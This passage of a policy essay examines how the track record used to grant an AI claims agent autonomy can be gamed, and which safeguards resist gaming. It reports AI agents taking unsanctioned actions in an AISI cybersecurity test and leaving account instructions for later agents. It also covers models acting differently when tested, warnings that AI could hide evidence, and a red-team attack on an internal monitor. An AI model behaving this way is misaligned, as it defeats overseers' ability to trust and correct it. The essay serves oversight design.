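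Chance alone can push a safe site's injury rate above its industry's average. Suppose a site has 100 workers and a true rate of two injuries a year, in an industry that averages three. Bad luck would put it above the average in 14% of single years and 8% of three-year periods. So finding 6% of member sites above the average over three years is, on its own, weak evidence that members had become dangerous.

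It is a weaker argument for doing nothing in the meantime. A site of the same size with twice the industry's average injury rate would exceed that average in 85% of single years. OSHA could have visited after one bad year and still waited for three before removing a site. Its policy allowed regional offices to act earlier on an unusual trend but didn't require it.

In what appears to be the latest audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) found that 23 of 1,410 members had reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016, and that OSHA's staff had followed up appropriately on all of them. This was a clear improvement on the undocumented cases of 2009. But the Inspector General couldn't confirm that staff had followed up on every death of a contract worker, because OSHA relied on members and workers for information. The audit began after a hotline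 complaint about one such death, and OSHA said it would change some of its processes, according to Safety+Health's *VPP and contract workers*. The programme was still running in 2023, when OSHA asked for public comments on how to modernise it.

The clearest failure in these audits is that OSHA was slow to remove sites. The injury logs and workers' accounts provide some evidence of false records, but too little to show how common they were. OSHA may also have selected sites poorly, since it admitted sites without properly verifying their injury rates, though most of the audits' findings concern sites that were already members.

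None of this shows that the exemption made workplaces more dangerous. OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. Only 46% responded to a survey it commissioned from Gallup, and nobody verified the answers. Based on the average size of a site, federally supervised members employed very roughly half a million people during the years GAO studied. That implies about one death a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally. The national figure includes farm accidents and murders, which are presumably rarer at member sites, and GAO's list of deaths may be incomplete. Even so, there is no sign that members were unusually deadly. The exemption's likelier effect was to remove routine visits that might have revealed problems before a scheduled review.

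### Performance Track

EPA ran a similar programme, the National Environmental Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. Members needed an environmental management system and a record of obeying the law, and they promised further improvements. In return, EPA gave them low priority for routine inspections.

EPA's Office of Inspector General (2007), in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*, examined 30 Performance Track members and found that only two had met all of their commitments. That result overstates how badly members did, because the other 28 would include any member that promised an ambitious cut in pollution and achieved most of it. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found little evidence that members were the top environmental performers EPA claimed to have attracted. Members stood out more for their interest in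 public outreach and recognition.

Performance Track therefore mainly shows a program selecting its members poorly. Missing a target isn't the same as falsifying a record, and neither study shows that lighter inspection caused members to miss their targets. The closest parallel for an AI gate is a rule that rewards developers for having the right documents and procedures. These are useful, but companies that are good at preparing applications may not have the most accurate agents.

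### Banks that measure their own risk

Large banks can use their own models to help set how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Under international rules introduced in the late 1990s, a model had to estimate *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital. Supervisors approved the model and then counted *exceptions*, the days on which losses exceeded the estimate.

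The required capital was normally the value at risk over ten days, multiplied by at least three. The multiplier stayed at three if the bank had no more than four exceptions in about 250 trading days. It rose to 3.4 with five exceptions and to four with ten or more.

An accurate model would produce about 2.5 exceptions a year. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its value at risk by 12% doubles the expected number to five. It still has a 44% chance of four exceptions or fewer, and then it holds 12% less capital than it should. With exactly five exceptions, the higher multiplier almost exactly cancels the saving. The bank therefore gains or breaks even about 62% of the time, compared with an honest bank whose multiplier is three. (This leaves out any other penalty that a supervisor might impose.)

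Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks underreported their risk. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was especially strong for banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a model based on calm markets will underestimate losses in a crisis even if nobody intends it to. To separate bad luck from strategy, Begley and colleagues used the fact that, under the rules, the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly with a bank's number of past exceptions. Their results support the view that banks underreported to save capital.

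This is the strongest evidence in these cases that a reward can distort a record. It concerns misleading estimates more than false entries, because a risk model involves many defensible choices. Banks that reported less risk got a lower capital requirement rather than an exemption from inspection. Their losses were still counted every day, which is how the researchers could detect the problem. An insurer would have more trouble detecting a similar distortion, because a claims agent's overpayment may never come to light, while trading losses appear in a bank's accounts within a day and are hard to dispute.

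### Firms that admitted their violations

Some firms have received lighter inspection after reporting their own failures. Under EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a firm can avoid punitive fines if it discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A firm must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rule, so it can't profit from deliberately violating it and then confessing. About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations in 2005.

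Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted inspections away from firms that had disclosed violations and committed to self-policing. These firms then improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. The environmental improvement matters because fewer inspections alone could reduce the number of recorded violations. Toffel and Short conclude that the firms deserved the lighter treatment.

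The study is good evidence that an exemption need not lead to worse behaviour. The exemption seems to have gone to the right firms, and there is no sign that regulators were too slow to withdraw it. This is probably because firms earned it by admitting failures, which a careless firm would often not have discovered, whereas not looking for failures makes a clean record easier to get. But firms chose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been improving anyway, so the study doesn't show that lighter inspection caused the improvement.

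Other research is less encouraging. Stafford cites an analysis by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that most disclosures in the policy's early years concerned reporting and record-keeping. They speculated that some firms might disclose minor violations to cover up others. An earlier study by Stafford found no significant evidence that the federal policy had affected overall compliance with hazardous waste rules.

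Stafford's model adds disclosure to Harrington's two groups. Firms can violate the rules deliberately, for example by not controlling their pollution, or accidentally, through a spill. In one numerical example, a firm in the heavily inspected group has an 80% chance of leaving it after disclosing a spill, compared with 20% after a clean inspection. More firms then look for spills, clean them up and report them. But some firms in the lightly inspected group stop controlling their pollution, because disclosure gives them an easier way back into that group if they are caught. Stafford finds that this happens only over a fairly small range of costs, though many firms might fall within it.

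A firm might even invent a spill to disclose it. Stafford rules this out by assuming a large enough penalty for fraudulent reports. Similarly, if an insurer rewarded its claims team for reporting errors, the team could report dozens of trivial ones, such as misspelt street names, and appear very open while leaving out incorrect payments.

### What exempt firms miss

An exemption can lead to more harm even when the record behind it is accurate, because inspections can prevent harm as well as measure it. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost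 of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales.

Because officials chose the workplaces at random, the inspections probably caused the fall. The result doesn't apply directly to the Voluntary Protection Programs, since a site with an excellent safety system has fewer hazards for an inspector to find. But it suggests that the firms in Toffel and Short's study that disclosed violations, which improved despite fewer inspections, might have improved more if they had been inspected more often.

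The study also suggests a way for a regulator to measure the effect of an exemption. OSHA could have chosen half of the qualifying sites by lottery, exempted only those, and compared injuries in the two halves using hospital or insurance records. An insurer with AI agents at many branches could run the same kind of test by exempting a random half of the qualifying agents from review.

A handler who reviews an AI agent's work and catches a wrong payment protects that claimant immediately. If the developer also uses the error to correct the agent, later claimants benefit too. This second effect is more like that of a safety inspection, and it disappears if the claims team corrects payments without telling the developer. In that case, the only harm from lighter review would be the errors that handlers would have caught.

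### What differs for AI

OSHA waited three years partly because a small site has few injuries, which makes its rate hard to judge. A random 5% check of the claims agent's yearly work would cover 10,500 claims and find about 122 errors, or roughly ten a month. If the agent's failure rate doubled, the insurer would probably notice within a month or two, so it would have much less excuse than OSHA for being slow to end an exemption.

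The same volume makes delay more harmful. An agent that stayed autonomous for six years at a failure rate of 1.16% would make about 14,600 errors at one insurer. If 50 insurers of the same size used it, the total would be about 730,000, and many of the errors would have the same cause. Factories in the Voluntary Protection Programs had different managers and machines, so a fault at one site didn't usually imply the same fault at all the others.

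Software also changes faster than a factory, so a review every three to five years, as in the Star programme, might examine a system that has little in common with the one that earned the exemption. The insurer would need to review the system when it is updated as well as at fixed intervals.

Machine logs let the insurer check past decisions, which most regulators can't do. In tax experiments that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people cheated less if an auditor who caught them would go back and check earlier years. When the auditor checked later years instead, people could cheat until they were caught and then behave honestly for a while. Cason and Gangadharan point out that environmental regulators usually can't check earlier years, because nobody can measure last year's emissions today. If an insurer keeps complete claim files and its 5% check reveals a new kind of error, it can search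 the other 95% of claims for the same error and correct those payments. This works only if the files contain enough information to show the correct payment, and if nobody with an interest in the result can alter them.

The firms in Harrington's model comply under the threat of heavier review because they care about future costs. The claims agent doesn't choose its failure rate in response to inspections, so the threat has to influence the developer or the claims team instead. If the developer has already been paid in full, returning the agent to full review may cost only the insurer.

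An insurer that has dismissed most of its claims handlers may hesitate to withdraw an AI agent's exemption, because it would need to hire and train replacements before it could check every decision again, or stop using the agent while it did so. OSHA could end a site's exemption without employing anyone new there, although it needed inspectors for later visits. An AI system's exemption could therefore be harder to withdraw than a factory's, even though evidence of a problem would arrive much sooner.

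## Ways to make a record harder to falsify

An insurer that would struggle to take autonomy back has more reason to check the record before granting it. No single safeguard deals with every distortion, since a team with a perfect log can still choose easy claims, and errors can still go unrecorded when claims are assigned at random. But several safeguards take little time, at least for an agent that works as fast as this one.

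### Letting someone else choose the tasks

The insurer can stop a claims team from sending the agent easy work by having a program draw claims at random from everything that arrives. The program has to record each draw before anyone opens the file, and the claim has to stay in the record whatever happens next, so that the record shows if a handler takes it over or the agent gives up halfway. Random draws lower the agent's probability of passing from 55%, when it gets only routine claims, to 3.0%.

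A random draw can still miss rare kinds of claims. If one claim in a hundred involves a fatal accident, 300 random claims have a 5% chance of including none. The insurer can draw extra claims of that kind and give each one less weight in the total. Stopping the team from giving the drawn claims special care, such as by phoning customers to complete their forms before the agent starts, is harder. The insurer could let the agent work under full review for three months and then pick 300 of its roughly 52,500 claims at random. The team would have to give special care to every claim from those three months, and it couldn't choose when the count starts or stops.

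The best evidence for taking such choices away from the interested party comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories went on to pollute less.

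The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. The factories resemble AI developers that choose and pay their evaluators, but factory emissions are easier to check than decisions on claims. A second technician can measure the same chimney, while two experienced handlers may disagree about what a claimant should have received.

### Registering the rules and the trials

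The insurer can make the terms of a trial harder to redefine later by writing down, before the first claim, what counts as a failure, how many claims the trial includes and which version of the agent is being tested. If it also registers every trial, including those the developer abandons, it knows how many attempts were made to get a clean record and can raise the required number of claims accordingly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend registering evaluation protocols in advance for audits of leading AI developers, so that nobody can choose the measure after seeing the results.

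Medicine offers some evidence that registering a trial's main outcome in advance matters. Researchers running large heart-disease trials for the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began doing this around 2000. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 trials published before then had reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since newer treatments also had to compete with better existing care.

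A registered rule can still be lenient, and somebody has to compare the final report with the registration. Cases that nobody foresaw also come up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when a new problem appears, and they warn that rigid standards lead to box-ticking and loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion. The insurer can allow changes to the rule if it dates each one and recounts the earlier claims under the new rule.

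Registration also has to extend beyond one insurer, because otherwise a developer could run private trials with other customers and register only the version that did best. The insurer can reduce this problem by counting only claims that arrive after registration.

### Logs that the agent and its operators can't edit

An outside checker can test the record against a log that neither the agent nor the claims team can change. By comparing the log with the list of incoming claims, the checker can find takeovers, abandoned claims and errors that someone corrected without reporting. The checker can also catch an agent that reported finishing work it never did. The checker needs the whole log, because a sample picked by the developer could leave out the same failures as the record.

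A log shows that the agent paid $1,200, but not that the policy required $1,500, so someone still has to judge the payment. The agent may also be able to reach the software that keeps the log. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat their observation tools as critical to security. Later that month METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities. The exercise shows what skilled people could get past the monitor, but not whether any agent had done the same.

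Access matters because it lets a checker contradict the company. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the risk was high.

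Even with good access, an auditor of a frontier developer can make deception harder but can't yet rule it out. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

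### How many claims to re-check

In the running example, leaving out half of the agent's failures stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds 5.8%. Suppose that independent staff re-check a random 5% of the 300 claims in the record. They have a 5% chance of finding a single hidden failure, which falls just short. If the claims team has hidden two, the chance that the staff find at least one is

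$$1-(1-0.05)^2 = 9.75\%,$$

which is comfortably enough.

An agent that hides more failures runs a greater risk, but its gain grows faster than the risk. The table averages over the number of failures the agent might have in 300 claims.

| Failures left out | Chance of discovery needed | Chance with a 5% re-check | Share to re-check so that concealment doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.8% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
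| Three quarters | 15.5% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| All | 38.8% | 16.0% | 14.1% |

A 5% re-check therefore deters people who would hide half the failures, but not those who would hide all of them. It is even less effective against a team that decides late in the run to hide a failure. Hiding a single failure on claim 290 is worth about $1.8 million, so the insurer would have to re-check about 36% of the claims to make it unprofitable.

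The staff could re-check all 300 claims. At $10 each this would cost $3,000, or $15,000 if a careful second look costs five times as much, and the decision is worth $2 million a year. Even an imperfect re-check of every claim is enough. If the staff notice 80% of errors and can prove deliberate concealment in half of those cases, a single hidden failure leads to a penalty 40% of the time. The calculation would be different for an agent that takes months over each task, because a second look may cost as much as the work.

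Sampling makes more sense for retained review, when the agent is settling 210,000 claims a year. The insurer should pick the claims after the agent has settled them, so that neither the agent nor the team knows beforehand which ones someone will check. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish *evaluation awareness*, in which a model changes its behaviour when it infers that it is being tested, from other kinds of misbehaviour. A check on finished work gives the agent fewer signs that it is being tested than a special test does.

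Retained review can also fail because the reviewers stop paying attention. The insurer can measure this by mixing files with known errors into the ones they review. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably catch about 70% of similar real ones, and the insurer can adjust the recorded failure rate for the errors they miss. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, and the insurer can't plant kinds of error it doesn't know about.

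### Punishing concealment more than failure

A higher penalty for concealment also discourages hiding failures, provided that auditors keep looking. The effect depends on how much the penalty exceeds the loss from admitting a failure. Under the insurer's gate that loss is very large, because one failure on claim 290 erases the whole run.

The insurer could soften this by letting the gate pass an agent that completes either 300 claims without a failure or about 475 with one. The calculation behind the rule of three gives both records the same 1% upper bound on the failure rate.

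| True failure rate | Pass probability, strict gate | Pass probability, softer gate | Discovery needed to deter hiding a failure on claim 290, strict | Same, softer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 93% | 40% | 6.7% |
| 1.16% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 36% | 32% |

Under the softer gate, a developer with a good agent has little reason to hide an unlucky failure, since the agent will probably get through the extra 185 claims. The developer of the worse agent is still almost as tempted to hide one, because its agent probably won't get through them. Auditors can therefore concentrate on developers with worse agents. The softer gate does admit slightly more bad agents, since it gives them a second way to pass.

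The penalty for concealment has to fall on someone who can prevent it. If the insurer fines the developer for a failure that a claims handler left out of the record, the developer will watch the handlers more closely only if it has access to them. Concealment is also hard to prove, because an unrecorded error may be an honest oversight. An insurer that punishes every oversight as fraud will make its staff afraid to re-open old claims.

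### Protecting people who report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to provide one.

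Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and NASA removes identifying details before storing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use these reports to penalise anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension when all of the following hold:

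- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The conditions reward people who promptly admit an honest mistake and don't protect people who break rules on purpose. They are also why the reports can't be used as a failure rate. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who thinks the FAA has noticed an error has an extra reason to report it. Some events may be reported twice and others not at all, and the system doesn't count the flights on which nothing went wrong.

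An insurer could use a similar channel to learn about new kinds of error. But if handlers could report an error there instead of in the record, they could use the channel to hide failures. The protection should therefore cover only the handler. A handler who promptly reports approving a wrong payment would face no discipline, but the payment would still count as a failure in the agent's record.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation system, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends reporting adverse events and protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

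Outside evaluators need protection because testing a system can break its terms of use, and because a company might sue over a damaging result. Brundage and colleagues propose *safe harbours*, legal protections that would shield researchers and auditors from certain lawsuits and from losing their accounts. To qualify, they would have to test in good faith under disclosed rules, report their findings responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and break no other law. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that an audit should have prevented. Developers could offer much of this by contract, without waiting for a law.

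A safe harbour protects people who look for failures, but it doesn't give them access to information. Employees often have the best information but may doubt that they can share it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear could keep failures out of a record whichever account of the dismissals is right.

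### A licence that only good agents are worth buying

An insurer or regulator could also set terms that attract good agents and put off bad ones. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible. A provider pays an entry fee $C$ and chooses a licence $\pi$, a rule that turns the evidence $Z$ from a test into the highest price the provider may charge. No licence allows a price above a cap $R$, which is larger than $C$. The scheme works if, for every provider that breaks the requirement, every licence satisfies

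$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(Z)] \le C,$$

while every provider that meets the requirement can find a licence with an expected value above $C$. Bad providers then expect no profit and stay out.

Suppose the insurer wants a failure rate below 1%, and autonomy is worth $2 million to the developer if the agent gets through 300 random claims without a failure. An agent that fails on exactly 1% of claims passes 4.9% of the time, so a trial is worth about $98,000 to its developer. If the insurer charges that much per trial, the developer of the 1.16% agent would expect about $60,000 in return and wouldn't enter, while the developer of an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would expect $1.48 million. Running twenty trials would add to the expected loss for a developer whose agent fails more than 1% of the time, because the fee applies to each one.

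Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of unacceptable results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two unacceptable systems must also be unacceptable. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose an agent's failure rate must be below 1% on car claims and below 1% on home claims. One model fails on 1.8% of car claims and no home claims, and another fails on 1.8% of home claims and no car claims. Neither is acceptable, but a developer that chooses between them at random for each claim gets a failure rate of 0.9% on both types. Singh and colleagues regard this as getting around the rule without improving either model. But claimants would see fewer errors in the category where each model was weak, so whether it counts as gaming depends on why the insurer had two limits.

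The theory assumes that providers are rational and know how good their systems are. An overconfident developer would pay the fee and enter anyway. The regulator sees only the system's outputs, which is realistic, but the scheme works only if the record of those outputs is honest. If the claims team leaves out half the failures, the 1.16% agent passes 17.5% of the time and its developer expects $350,000, well above the fee. The licence deals with bad luck, repeated trials and private knowledge about quality, but it relies on the other safeguards to prevent a false record.

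### Insurance priced on past claims

Liability insurance could have a similar effect if worse agents cost more to insure. But when an underwriter bases premiums on past claims, the policyholder has a reason to avoid making them, which is why motorists with a no-claims discount sometimes pay for small repairs themselves. Suppose the insurer in the running example buys cover for its agent's mistakes, and each mistake it reports will add $3,000 to its later premiums. It will settle any mistake that costs less than that to settle without reporting it. The injured claimant still gets paid, but the underwriter sees only the large errors, so the agent looks more reliable than it is.

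Another problem with pricing on past losses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is that AI systems change too fast for old losses to predict new ones. The paper recommends also using scores from performance evaluations. This shifts some of the incentive from suppressing claims to shaping the tests, so the underwriter would need the same random tasks and registered rules as the insurer. The paper also suggests that underwriters require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would at least make the large errors informative.

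The paper's most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. According to the paper, the improved practices contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. Like the aviation reports, the pooled claims didn't need to be complete to be useful for finding out how things went wrong.

### A published denominator

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) also names the two models responsible and gives the number of runs each had.

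| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, combines rates of 21% for one model, 3% for another and zero for the rest. Counting actions instead of runs would give a different impression, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

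The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary work, an outsider would have to exclude those runs and allow for the open internet access and disabled safeguards. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

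The count also depends on what the agents were allowed to do. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI adds that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. These accounts are compatible, but a developer that wants a clean record could cite the missing instructions to argue that some of the actions broke no rule.

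AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, so it found the problem through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began. It then searched all 122 runs and has begun auditing older evaluations. An evaluator reporting on its own mistake also has a stake in the result, and AISI plans an independent review by METR.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both programmes have since begun, on different terms.

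By October 15, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish.

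The terms were still changing days earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because they are short pilots with limited access to staff and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can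 publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

METR's task is the closest of these to checking a track record, because it could show how many failures the developer overlooks. None of the published agreements sets a gate, and none has the evaluator count an agent's tasks and failures to decide how much autonomy it gets. The companies also choose their evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for evaluation work while the two run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has objected to such commercial ties in an open letter.

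Almost all of this is voluntary, as is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. State law may add some requirements. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits of frontier developers. Illinois has since adopted an audit law, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a customer find an auditor and check who they are, but it can't show how much the auditor was able to see. An insurer also couldn't learn from an audit of a developer's safety procedures how often the claims agent pays the wrong amount.

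### Should a record ever be enough?

The most cautious position is that nobody should relax review because of a record alone. A record covers only past tasks in a particular setting, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out, because it takes about 30,000 clean tasks to exclude a failure that happens once in 10,000. AISI's experience supports this position. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. People who hold this position would also want limits on the damage an agent can do, such as a cap on each payment, and an explanation of why the agent should work on tasks it hasn't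 encountered.

Others would accept a record if someone independent had gathered it. Most of the distortions arise only when an interested party chooses the tasks, applies the counting rule or keeps the log, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who does these things can change the results a great deal. An independent record for a claims agent would cost very little, whereas reviewing every claim indefinitely would cost the insurer $2.1 million a year, even if the agent hardly ever failed, and would take up the time of people who could be handling difficult claims. An independent record doesn't solve the problem of updates or rare failures, but the insurer can repeat the trial after a large update and keep a cap on payments.

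The third position accepts some gaming because the prospect of autonomy also encourages developers to improve their systems. Even a distorted record can help distinguish good agents from bad ones. If operators hide half of all failures, an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes 86% of the time and one with a 1.16% rate passes 17.5% of the time, so the better agent is still about five times as likely to pass. Cream skimming did little harm to the efficiency of US job training, and firms that earned lighter inspection by admitting violations went on to improve. A developer whose agent can never earn autonomy has less reason to spend $300,000 on halving the agent's errors. Strict safeguards may also discourage that spending, especially by small developers.

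If reviewers catch 70% of the agent's errors, full review leaves about 35 wrong payments per 10,000 claims. To match that with only 5% of claims reviewed, the agent would have to cut its failure rate from 1.16% to 0.36%, a 69% reduction. If tired reviewers catch only 30% of errors, a 29% reduction would be enough.

The case for tolerating some gaming therefore depends on how good full review is and how far failure rates fall when autonomy is on offer. An insurer can measure both. It could test full review by planting errors, and it could measure the effect of offering autonomy by offering the gate at a random half of its branches and having independent staff re-check claims at all of them. The re-checks would also show whether the offer had led teams to hide more failures. The disagreement between the two stricter positions depends on whether an independent record predicts later failure rates.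 If agents that pass an independent trial keep failing at about the rate it implied, including after updates and on unfamiliar claims, there is much less reason to refuse them autonomy. If their failure rates often jump, an honest record is not a good enough reason to grant it.
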